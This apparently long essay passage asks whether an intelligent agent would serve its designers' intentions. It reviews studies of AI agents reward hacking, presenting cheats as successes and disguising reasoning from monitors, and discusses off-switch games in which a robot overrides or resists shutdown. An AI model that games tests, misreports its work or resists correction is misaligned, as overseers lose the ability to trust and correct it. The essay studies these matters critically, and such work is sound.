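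The study covered seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with 180 runs planned for each. Two AI judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, partly because it recorded no experiment in many of its runs. The rate was 82.5% on the lookup task but only 16.3% on a task where the labels were coin flips and honest work could not beat chance.

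Half of the runs had no warning about shortcuts, and their instructions said the goal was simply to get the best score. An agent that used a lookup in those runs was arguably following its instructions. The other runs added a rule against such shortcuts, but the hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often with the rule than without it.

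Prasad and colleagues used another AI to look for signs that the agents recognised what they were doing. For six of the seven agents, it found some awareness in at least 88% of the hacked runs. But an agent can notice a shortcut without knowing that people would object to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its hacked runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% and submitted the work anyway, which is much better evidence that it knowingly departed from what was intended.

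Training is probably part of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models. One model in each pair had gone through further reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. The further training raised the rate of reward hacking by 32% to 170% across eight settings, including programming, sales and customer service. In one setting, a model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

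An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research comes even closer to Help and Tile. As Rogero describes it, the researchers fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded, then tested what it did when the grader rewarded something other than what the people preferred. o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and increasingly so as its training went on.

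Other tests have found much less reward hacking. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) summarises the results of the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which tested 13 models on tasks that required tools. The newest Claude models never exploited a loophole, DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time, and making the tasks harder to exploit cut the rate by 87.7%. Rogero adds that models that don't hack on the benchmark's standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions. He also finds that studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more often, but in METR's June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents also went beyond the scope their developers had authorised.

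### What developers ask for, and how often they get it

Developers work hard to get models to act on what people mean. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, and give priority to those with higher authority when they conflict. If an instruction leaves something open, the model should fill in the details while limiting side effects, for instance by preferring steps it can undo.

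Following a designer's intentions can mean not sharing the designer's goal. OpenAI says its goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It also says that no model, however capable, could work out the right behaviour from a short goal such as "be helpful and safe". It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but says that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

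Besides training models on ratings, developers use deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of the rules and reasons about them before answering. OpenAI admits that its models still fall short of the Model Spec. One reason it gives, which Help and Tile illustrates, is that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

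*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios that measure how well models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI interprets the results as broad and real improvement over time, with a small part of the gain due to judging older models by newer rules. OpenAI is evaluating its own models, but the trend is what Kruel would have expected.

Models have more trouble with requirements that nobody has stated. In an example from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a shop's online checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The owner has not thought about double charging, but the shop's records show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, so a good engineer would make sure that each customer pays only once. Such inferences seem to be needed often. In 100 real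 conversations between users and programming agents, 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary, and the agent could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks like the checkout, each with five requirements that an agent could discover by reading the project's files or running its code. The opening instruction stated at most two of these, and often none. When the instructions spelled out all five, eight leading models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks. With only the opening instruction, their success rates dropped by 53 to 67 percentage points, and the best model completed 28%.

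Those figures count a task as a success only if the agent meets all five requirements, so they leave out a good deal of partial success. The researchers told models in one condition to treat the user's instruction as the complete specification, and in another to treat it as evidence of what the job needed. Models told to treat it as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements at the first attempt, or about one or two more out of five. So current models can infer some of what people leave unsaid and will act on it, at least when a developer's prompt tells them to try.

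The agents mostly failed these tasks because they did not work out what the job required, whereas o3, in METR's test, could say what its user wanted but did something else. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and attributed 72 to mishandled evidence. Some agents invented a rule when the project documented a different one. Others ran a check that printed the violation, then ignored it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found similar problems in the maintenance of live computer systems, testing five agent configurations on 69 families of tasks. Agents often acted on the wrong target when the instruction did not make the target clear, and signs of how much damage a mistake could do had little effect on them.

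### When developers permit the shortcut

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

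A different remedy, inoculation prompting, was more successful. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, and the model then picks up less of the wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives a range of such prompts. The most permissive asks the model to hack whenever it can, because this will help researchers find flaws in their training tasks. At the other extreme, one describes these hacks as something only dangerously misaligned AIs would do.

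Permission may help because it changes what else the model learns when it cheats. Suppose a model passes a test with the same trick in two training runs, but has permission to use it in only one. Without permission, training strengthens a trick that the model can tell nobody wants, which may also strengthen a general tendency to disregard what people want. With permission, the model still learns to cheat on the test, but it learns this as a way of doing what the developers asked. Rogero gives a similar explanation, although he says that the reasons for the effect are poorly understood and that Anthropic's researchers recommend the method as one defence among several.

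If this explanation is right, information about the developers' intentions does influence what a model becomes, since the trick is identical in both runs. Hibbard and Loosemore could fairly cite this as support for their view that a mind's knowledge will shape its goals. But knowing what the developers intended can move a model away from those intentions as well as toward them. In the run without permission, the model learned to disobey partly because it understood what people wanted. A model that had no idea what its developers intended might have become less dangerous after the same training.

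A more mundane explanation is that the model might learn to associate hacking with the permissive words and behave well afterwards because those words are absent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which Rogero cites for gaps in the method, argues that common remedies can leave the wider misbehaviour in place but make it appear only when particular cues are in the context. A test without those cues would miss it. On this account, inoculation prompting shows only that models respond to words about intentions, not that they track the intentions themselves.

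### Are these systems rational agents?

Loosemore and Kruel expected a machine that was wrong about its makers' wishes to be wrong about much else. But GPT-5 had the best results of the eight models on the ordinary versions of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, and still cheated on more than half of the impossible repairs. This is evidence against the competence reading of "must", at least as a general rule about capable systems. It is weaker evidence about machines that could overpower people. METR found most of the hacks it saw easy to spot, and the models described them openly.

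The results are much weaker evidence that an agent can be fully rational and still disregard what its makers meant, because it is not clear that language models are rational agents. An agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choice whenever its beliefs and options are the same, unless it is indifferent between the options. The agents in *BAITBENCH* sometimes took a shortcut and sometimes left the same kind of shortcut alone. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports that models are quite sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Some inconsistency is to be expected, since models usually choose their words partly at random, but it still makes it hard to tell what a model prefers, as opposed to what it tends to do.

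GPT-5's response to the offer of a way out is easier to reconcile with stable preferences, since a system that preferred handing the task back to cheating, and cheating to honest failure, would behave in much the same way. Other cases look more like a failure of self-control. *Tmax* (2026) describes a model, TMAX-9B, that was asked to break a cipher. It copied the secret key from the program's internal data, then wrote in its notes that this was cheating and "I need to fix this!" It submitted the solution anyway, on the grounds that the instructions did not forbid it. A person who did this would be acting against their own better judgement, which is a standard example of irrationality. If models do the same when they reward hack, we can learn little from their behaviour about what a rational agent would do.

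Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a slight tendency for models to reward hack more when given more time to think, whereas lapses ought to become rarer. All six models they compared hacked more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although three of the differences were within the margin of error. However, two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning at all. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model that hacks once in a session almost always does it again. When Prasad and colleagues asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, 56.3% of the runs involved reward hacking, compared with 55.6% without the request. These results suggest that reward hacking is more a settled tendency than a momentary lapse.

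Much of the evidence about what models know also depends on what they write about themselves, and they may misreport their reasons. o3's ten answers of "no" might reflect what it was trained to say about such conduct. They still show that it could tell what the user wanted, but they are poor evidence of why it did something else. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models mentioned loopholes more often after reinforcement learning, but could not tell whether the models were thinking about loopholes more or only writing about them more. Rogero warns that if developers train a model using a monitor that reads its notes, the model may learn to disguise its reasoning and go on hacking. If a later model's notes never mentioned cheating, its developers would have to check its work to find out whether it had stopped cheating or only stopped writing about it.

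## Would an agent uncertain about its objective defer to its designer?

Nobody wrote a utility function for o3 or GPT-5, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how an agent with a carefully written one would act. A utility function can make acting on people's wishes the agent's best policy. The best-known designs of this kind come from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In these designs, the agent's objective is whatever a particular person wants, and the agent has to find out what that is.

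### A game with a shared payoff

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the reward someone is pursuing from how they act. A robot should not adopt that reward as its own, because after watching its owner drink coffee every morning, it would want to drink coffee too. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by making the human and the robot partners in a game. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's reward function, but only the human knows what that function is. The robot starts with a probability for each function the human might have, and revises these probabilities as it watches her. Researchers now often call this set-up an *assistance game*.

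In one of the paper's examples, a robot makes paperclips and staples for a human but does not know how much she values one relative to the other. It can make 50 of each, or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip and a staple are together worth 1 to her. If the robot has no idea which she prefers, it expects 45 from specialising and 50 from making both, so it makes both. If it learns that a paperclip is worth 0.9 and a staple 0.1, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 81. Learning what she wants raises the robot's payoff, so it does not need to be given learning as a separate goal.

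She also has a reason to teach it. Suppose she can make two items herself before the robot starts, and a paperclip is worth 0.55 to her. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But the robot might then conclude that she wants 90 more, which would be worth 49.5 to her, while 50 of each item would be worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.1 on her own items but gains 0.5 on the robot's.

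### The off-switch game

An agent with this kind of objective can also have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a plan but does not know the plan's value to the human, $u$. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off. If either switches the robot off, the payoff is 0.

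Suppose the human knows $u$ and stops the plan exactly when $u$ is negative. Acting at once is worth $E[u]$ to the robot, and switching itself off is worth 0. Deferring is worth $E[\max(u,0)]$, because the human lets good plans through and turns bad ones into zeros. Whatever $u$ turns out to be, $\max(u,0)$ is at least as large as $u$ and at least as large as 0. The same must be true on average, so

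$$E[\max(u,0)] \geq \max(E[u],\,0)$$

Deferring is therefore never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way.

For example, say the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the probability that the plan is good rises to 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9, so even a very confident robot does slightly better by deferring.

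### Where the deference comes from

In this calculation, the robot's payoff is $u$, the plan's value to the human. The smile-counter's payoff is the number of smiles. If it proposed Tile and waited, its designers would switch it off and it would get no smiles, and learning what they meant would not make up for that.

Making the smile-counter uncertain about its objective would not be enough to change this. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) compares the Berkeley approach to telling an AI to maximise whatever is written in an envelope that it may not open. If the designers wrote the contents, a shout of "No!" from them is excellent evidence about what they wrote. But if someone chose the contents at random and sealed the envelope before anyone could look, the designers' protest is not evidence about the contents. The AI is just as uncertain as before,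 but it now does best to act on its own guess.

In one version of the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the human with a random event that lets the plan go ahead with a fixed probability $r$, whatever the plan is worth. Deferring is then worth $r \times E[u]$, which is never more than the value of the better alternative, acting or switching off. If the plan is 99% likely to be good and a coin toss replaces the human, deferring is worth 4.85 and acting is worth 9.7. If a human's decision were equally unrelated to the plan's value, the robot would have the same reason to protect its switch from the human as from a random trigger such as lightning.

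The off-switch result is about agents whose objective is tied to a person's preferences from the start, so it does not show that a rational agent will take on its designer's aims. Somebody has to give the agent that objective, which is very close to the conformity goal but differs from it in two ways. First, the person need not be the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer, and that robot serves the customer even where the designer would have wanted something else. Second, the robot aims at what the person prefers rather than what she said or intended at the time, so it has a reason to disobey her when it thinks she is making a mistake.

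### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human still stops every bad plan but also wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to one who blocks 5% of good plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.55 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the plan has a 0.99 probability of being good, the robot now does better by acting without asking. Her mistakes would lower its payoff by about 0.5 on average, while her blocking of bad plans would raise it by only 0.2. It would defer to her only if she blocked fewer than about 2% of good plans. At a probability of 0.6, it would defer even to someone who blocked nine good plans in ten, because deferring would still be worth 0.6, more than acting or switching off.

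Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Later formal work also focuses on human fallibility. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models a robot that cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational human will never disable its switch. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. The bottom row of the table shows that some uncertainty may not be enough.

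*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which a robot, Rob, can book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the answer he hears is the opposite of what she wants, Rob should book without asking.

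Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Suppose the chance of a misleading answer is 2%. Rob would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer before deciding, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. This is because, even after she says no, there is about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and the booking is worth 45 to her on average if she would like it, compared with an average loss of only 5 if she would not. So an agent can want to know what people think, ask them, and still overrule them in order to do what it believes they want.

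This might be reasonable if Rob's initial probabilities are sensible, but if they are not, Rob may be ignoring good advice. Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to state the right objective. Once signals can mislead, designers instead have to give the agent the right initial probabilities over objectives, which is presumably just as hard. The stakes may also be much higher than a hotel bill. In another of Russell's examples, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it were confident enough that people would accept this, it might go ahead without asking.

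Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot very uncertain about everything, but then it would not know which plans were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that usefulness falls further when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### The written reward as evidence

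Like people's reactions, a reward function is evidence of what its designer wants, even if she wrote it badly. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) have the agent interpret the written reward in light of the situations its designer had in mind when she wrote it.

They tested this in a simple grid world called Lavaland. The designer, Alice again, writes a reward that sends a robot quickly to a target while keeping it off the grass. Her training map contains only grass, dirt and targets. The robot is then put to work on a map with lava, which Alice forgot might exist. It assumes that she was more likely to write a given reward if that reward produces behaviour she would like on the training map:

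$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

Here $V$ is the average true reward from that behaviour, and $\beta$ is how skilled Alice is at writing rewards. Two candidates for the true reward might differ only in that one heavily penalises lava. On a map without lava, $V$ is the same for both, so the reward Alice wrote is not evidence for one over the other. The robot remains as unsure about lava as it was before it read her reward, even though that reward contains no penalty for lava.

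That uncertainty does not by itself keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot thought it was equally likely to lose 10 or gain 10 by crossing lava, the average would be 0, and an agent maximising expected reward would be indifferent to crossing. The robot in the off-switch game responds to its uncertainty because the human's choice can resolve it, but in Lavaland there is nobody to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore added a cautious rule, under which the robot samples plausible reward functions and picks the route with the best worst-case reward. With this rule, the robot ended up in the lava much less often than one that took Alice's reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. It did worse when a classifier first forced every patch of ground into one of the three familiar types.

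The method could deal with Tile in the same way. While the agent was too weak to make artificial faces, a reward for smiles and a reward for happy people would have led to much the same behaviour. An agent that treated the smile column as evidence would keep both readings open. Compared with doing nothing, Help is good on both readings and Tile is terrible on one of them, so the cautious rule chooses Help. Yudkowsky's 2006 objection to Hibbard was based on this gap in the agent's training, but here the gap helps the designers because the agent treats it as a reason for care.

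This approach works only if the agent is trying to find out what its designers wanted and the candidates it considers include something close to the right answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Their model treats Alice's errors as independent, so she could mislead the robot if she always erred in the same direction.

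Caution may also weaken the case for deference. The off-switch result resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off by its own estimate. Neth observes that this can fail for agents that give extra weight to the worst case, because they also give extra weight to the risk that the information will mislead them. It can also fail for an agent that is unsure it will update its beliefs correctly, as any realistic agent should be. Designers who make a robot cautious enough to avoid lava might therefore lose the guarantee that it will seek their input.

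### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the plan only by watching what the human does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection to making machines obedient by making them uncertain about their objective.

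Suppose an AI thinks that its true objective is one of two, with equal probability, and that people know which. If it picks one and pursues it, it gets 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which averages 50. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right objective themselves, but less ably, and achieve 70. Given only these options, it should let them. But it could also prevent people from switching it off, study them until it knows which objective is right, and then achieve 100. An AI that expects to be able to do this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

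If the AI would end up with the right objective, people would get 100 too and might not mind. The danger is that its way of learning could lead it to the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that wants to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Its designers realise something has gone wrong and argue that it should let them shut it down, since it doesn't yet know which colour they prefer. It asks them, they say red, and it no longer needs them. The AI consulted people about the part of its objective it was uncertain about, the colour, but it was always certain that it wanted to make paperclips.

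Russell replied, in comments that Astral Codex Ten published, that an AI could be certain of such an absurd objective only if its designers had given every alternative a probability of zero. An alternative with even a tiny probability can become likely as evidence accumulates. If the right objective starts at one in a million, and each observation is twice as likely under that objective as under its rival, the two will be about equally likely after 20 observations, and the right one will be about a thousand times as likely after 30.

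Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop learning while still uncertain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, and will then pursue the average of the objectives that are left. He expects that, for any learning rule people now know how to state, this average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Russell's argument works only if the right objective is among those the AI considers and predicts something the others do not. "What people want" and "what people say they want when a machine asks them" might both fit almost everything the AI ever sees, and more observations of the same kind would not show which is right. Yudkowsky's worry is therefore serious, though this does not show that every learning rule would fail so badly.

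Russell also pointed out that staying on and watching is a plan too. The AI might be using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, so unless it is sure that watching is harmless, it has a reason to ask permission to watch. This is a good reply for an AI that would learn something from a refusal. But if the AI thinks it can soon find out everything it could learn from a refusal, and that people sometimes refuse by mistake, it belongs in the bottom row of the table.

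His last point was that if the AI's final objective gave people at least 99.9% of what the right one would have given them, they would probably still be far better off than they could have made themselves. That is surely true, but it measures the error in the objective by the outcome. An objective can contain 999 of the 1,000 things people need and still produce a terrible outcome if the missing one is oxygen.

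This dispute stems from a disagreement about what the design is for. Writers on AI safety call a system *corrigible* if people can stop and correct it even when its goals are wrong, and *sovereign* if its goals are so good that nobody needs to. Yudkowsky argued that a perfect learning rule would produce a sovereign, but a flawed one would produce a machine that refuses to let anyone fix the flaw. Arbital explains that the AI would judge a new learning rule by its present one, just as the smile-counter judges a new utility function by the one it has.

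### "Do What I Mean"

Yudkowsky had raised a simpler version of this worry in a 2011 warning, which Loosemore quotes, that programmers could get a "Do What I Mean" instruction wrong. He thought it an extremely good idea to give an AI code that checks whether its programmers are satisfied with the rest of its code. But he warned that if the AI's preference is to maximise their satisfaction, rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than any improvement to the code.

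Loosemore thought this made no sense. He imagined checking code as a separate part of the program that compares the AI's motivations with what the programmers say they intended. In his retelling, the AI plans to fill the universe with smiley faces and asks the programmers first, as it must, but they object. It then decides to abduct them and rewire their brains so that they will say yes. Loosemore asked why an AI that is supposed to check with the programmers before it acts would rewire their brains without asking about that first. He doubted that the AI could be excused from all its constraints because a plan was more efficient.

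The two were describing different programs. Suppose improving the code would bring the programmers' satisfaction to 80 out of 100, and rewiring their brains would bring it to 100. An AI that maximises satisfaction will rewire them. Loosemore's AI needs approval for everything it does, so it would first have to ask the programmers whether it may rewire their brains, and they would say no. His answer works against the story as he tells it, because an AI that must check every plan must also check this one.

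But someone still has to design the check, and an AI strongly motivated to win approval will look for gaps in it. It might describe its plan misleadingly, or split the plan into steps that each sound harmless. The check is therefore much safer if the AI being checked has no strong motive to get around it.

Assistance games deal with brain-rewiring differently. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formal definition, the human's reward function is fixed before the game begins. A robot that rewired her to enjoy smiley faces would still have to score the result by what she originally wanted, so it would gain nothing. But real preferences change, sometimes because of what a machine suggests. If designers have the robot serve whatever people want at the moment, it may again have a reason to make them easier to please. Neth says this danger would remain even if AI agents always let people switch them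 off.

Someone must also decide which parts of a person's behaviour reveal what she wants. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an author who spends a day writing and deleting paragraphs while cursing the keyboard, and who presumably does not want more days like it. On this view, designers must write down the rules for inferring human preferences instead of the preferences themselves, and must get those rules right the first time. Russell objected that this is still progress, because someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head may well be able to write a procedure that finds it and prove the procedure correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves. But a square root is easy to check by squaring it, and nobody has a comparable test for a theory of what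 people want.

Even a correct rule would be of little use without a way to build it into a system. Astral Codex Ten saw no natural place in current training methods for uncertainty about a hidden objective. Russell replied that this is a limitation of deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly.

Other designers would rather not give an AI such an ambitious objective. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely and reject options such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. This approach depends mostly on how the system judges its own actions, rather than on whether it shares people's long-term goals. Carlsmith thinks this leaves more room for error, because a flawed objective can be disastrous when a superintelligence pursues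 it as hard as it can, whereas a flawed aversion to deceiving people only has to work in the situations that arise. He accepts that an AI that also has long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its aversions don't rule out. He also says that relying on such aversions seems extremely dangerous in machines that are more intelligent than people and have otherwise strange motives.

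## Does reason, or being made for a purpose, oblige an agent to serve its designer?

Designers who follow Russell's approach tie the agent's objective to what people want. The smile-counter's designers did not, and so far it has neither contradicted itself nor shown itself incompetent. Like the consistent and skilled forger, it might still be doing something it ought not to do. Establishing that requires a reason that applies to the agent whatever it wants. Such a reason might come from the fact that somebody made the agent for a purpose, or from reason itself, if reason can determine what an agent should aim at as well as how to achieve it.

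### What is an artefact for?

A toaster that burns every slice is a bad toaster because it fails at its function, and this judgment doesn't depend on the toaster wanting anything. Similarly, if the smile-counter's function is to make people happy, then it seems to be malfunctioning when it covers the world with artificial faces.

Philosophers disagree about where functions come from. On an intention-based account, an artefact is for whatever its maker meant it to do. This explains why a prototype that never works still has a function. It doesn't explain the function of aspirin as well, since its makers sold it as a painkiller and many people now take it to prevent blood clots.

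The best-known history-based account of function is Ruth Millikan's, from her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping, which is part of why hearts exist today. The noise played no such role. A thing can have a function in this sense without anyone intending it, and without ever performing it, as most sperm cells never fertilise an egg. For a newly invented tool, which has no ancestors, Millikan derives the function from the maker's intention, and she traces the human capacity to form intentions to its own history.

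The two accounts can imply opposite conclusions about whether a trained machine is malfunctioning. Training keeps the adjustments that raise a score, so on a history-based account the function of the machine's parts is plausibly to raise that score. If the score counted smiles, an agent that carries out Tile is doing what its history selected it to do. Tile is a malfunction only because the maker intended something else. So the argument from function works only if the functions given by the intention-based account, or Millikan's derived functions, take priority over those set by the machine's training history.

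### Contraception

Even if they do, and the smile-counter is defective by its makers' standard, the argument still has to show that this gives the agent a reason to change.

People are a good test because they are agents whose history of selection is well understood. Sexual desire exists largely because it led our ancestors to have children. A woman who takes the contraceptive pill prevents the result that explains why she has the desire, so by the history-based standard, her desire is not doing what it is for. It hardly follows that she is making a mistake. She may already know a great deal of evolutionary biology, and learning more would hardly give her a reason to stop. She may have reasons to want children, but those would be things like the pleasure of raising them. The pill is also working as its makers intended, so the same act fails by one function and succeeds by another.

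A defect matters to whoever wants the thing to work. If a toaster is broken, its owner has a reason to mend it, but the defect gives the toaster itself no reason to do anything.

A defender of the argument can object that natural selection has no mind, so contraception frustrates nobody's wishes. A designer has actual wishes, and perhaps those carry an authority that a blind process lacks. This is a fair objection to relying on evolution alone, but a designer's intention seems to add little by itself. Suppose a couple have a daughter so that somebody will run the farm, and they tell her so, but she becomes a nurse. She may owe them something for years of care, or the village may need the farm's milk, and either would be a reason to go back. But both reasons would hold if her parents had never planned anything, and their plan would give her no reason to follow it if it had been for her to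 rob travellers.

Someone might answer that children have interests of their own and a smile-counter may have none. That could well justify the designers in rewriting the machine without asking it, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to aim at what they intended, which the argument was meant to do.

Writers on AI risk also use contraception as evidence of what optimisation tends to produce. Selection for reproduction produced humans who pursue many other things, and who kept pursuing them after learning what selection had favoured. This one case is enough to refute the claim that any agent that knows what it was made for will do it. It is suggestive at best as a prediction about AI, because it is a single case, most people still want children, and developers can inspect and retrain a system in ways that natural selection never could.

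### Purposes from outside

Aristotle held that a natural thing has the source of its characteristic changes within itself, as an acorn does when it grows into an oak, while an artifact such as a bed does not. If a bed catches fire, it burns because it is wood, but its purpose of being slept on comes from the carpenter and not from anything in the wood.

Fourie (2025), in *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems*, used this framework to question the habit of treating an AI's pursuit of power or self-preservation as a malfunction. Fourie first wrote that an artefact's form and material give rise to effects "distinct from their designers' intentions", and that these tendencies result from the machine's constitution. A revised version, *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie 2025), qualifies the claim about constitution. Silicon conducts electricity by its nature, but it has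 no natural tendency to acquire resources. That tendency comes from what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, which is necessity relative to an end. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks or a substitute. If a machine has a long-term end and works where resources are scarce, it will need to acquire them, whether or not anyone listed this among its goals. Fourie also allows for accidents, as when Aristotle's man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet somebody who owes him money.

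On this account, a smile-counter that starts buying up factories isn't broken, because it needs factories to increase what it counts. Fourie concludes that such tendencies can't be removed like a bug, so people should manage them, for instance by limiting how far ahead a system plans. However, the phrase "imposed end" is ambiguous, since it covers both what the designers wanted and what they in fact rewarded. The necessity comes from whichever of these actually drives the machine. But if Aristotle is right that an artefact's purpose lies outside it, then having a purpose is very different from having a motive, and the argument from function wrongly equated the two.

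Aristotle also thought that a thing does well by performing its characteristic role well, but an agent could take its role very seriously on these terms and still refuse to let its designers switch it off. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a constitution, or set of written principles for an AI, that is drawn from the *Nicomachean Ethics* and could lead to such a refusal. The constitution places the agent's good in performing its role excellently, but it ranks the agent's own rational virtue first and commends helping people so far as this exercises that virtue. One of its articles says that such a being must not will its own negation in response to appetite, anger or humiliation.

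### Hume, and the case for orthogonality

The other possible source of the obligation is reason. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A walker who believes a bridge is rotten stays off it only because she wants to stay alive. Hume even said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. If he was right, knowing what its designers intended would not move the smile-counter to act unless it also had a relevant desire.

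The orthogonality thesis claims less than Hume's view, though it looks like that view applied to machines. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed it, with some caveats, only as a claim about what is possible. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes a later passage in which he says that Hume's view can support the thesis, but that the thesis does not presuppose it. Even if certain beliefs can motivate by themselves, an intelligent agent might never form them, or might have stronger opposing motives.

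Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives the fullest defence of the thesis. He concedes that the thesis is literally false, and sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for any agent to consult. He then defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. Idealised agents such as AIXI already work with any reward they are given. For agents that could exist in the real world, he argues that anyone who denies the claim must believe there is some goal such that a whole society, strongly motivated and given a million years and huge resources, could not build an efficient machine that pursued it. They must also believe that neither evolution nor training could ever produce one.

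Armstrong then describes ways to build such machines. People with a gun to their heads will work hard and cleverly at almost anything. Similarly, a designer could write a program with an intelligent part that cares about its own survival and a simple part that checks progress towards the goal and threatens to erase the intelligent one. For machines beyond human level, Armstrong imagines an *oracle*, a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. A human-level AI with any goal could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and pick the best by its own standard. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks that all superintelligences end up with the same goals must therefore hold that oracles are impossible, or that they stop working when an agent with the wrong goal consults them.

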